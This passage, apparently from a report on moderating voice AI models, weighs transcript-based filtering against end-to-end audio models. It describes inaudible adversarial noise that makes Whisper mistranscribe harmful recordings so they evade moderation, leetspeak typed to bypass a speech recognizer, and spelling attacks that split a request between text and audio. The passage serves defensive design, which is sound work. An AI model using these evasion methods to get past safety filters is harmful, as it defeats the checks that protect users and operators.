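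Another option is to have the voice model transcribe the speech in a separate request, which OpenAI recommends for reducing mismatches. In OpenAI's examples, this costs three to five times as much as the ordinary transcript when the model transcribes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it also receives the whole conversation. The transcript still comes from a second run with different instructions, so it may not match how the model interpreted the speech the first time. The voice model also follows instructions better than a dedicated recognizer does, so a caller might be able to get it to leave something out.

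An attacker can also deliberately interfere with a separate recognizer. Chen and colleagues transcribed HarmGen's finished recordings with Whisper, and a moderation check on the transcripts caught at least 66% of the recordings for every attack. They then added noise, tuned to be inaudible, that made Whisper write something unrelated. Detection fell substantially, and the average harmfulness score for the split sentences dropped from 0.79 to 0.50.

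This test was on generated speech, but a caller could try adding similar noise to a recorded request. In a cascade, this would mostly fail because the text model would also receive the wrong transcript. With an end-to-end model, it would work if the noise made the separate recognizer's transcript wrong while the model still interpreted the speech correctly. For end-to-end models, checking the answer is therefore more dependable than checking the request.

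Transcription also offers no protection against typed text. OpenAI's Realtime sessions accept typed messages as well as speech, so if an app has a text box, a user can type "g4rd3n" and bypass the speech recognizer. The operator then needs a text filter that can handle character tricks, as the operator of a text chatbot does.

The spelling attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini-audio split the request between text and audio, so a filter that checked each part separately could pass both. The software should put the transcribed word back into the typed sentence before the filter checks it.
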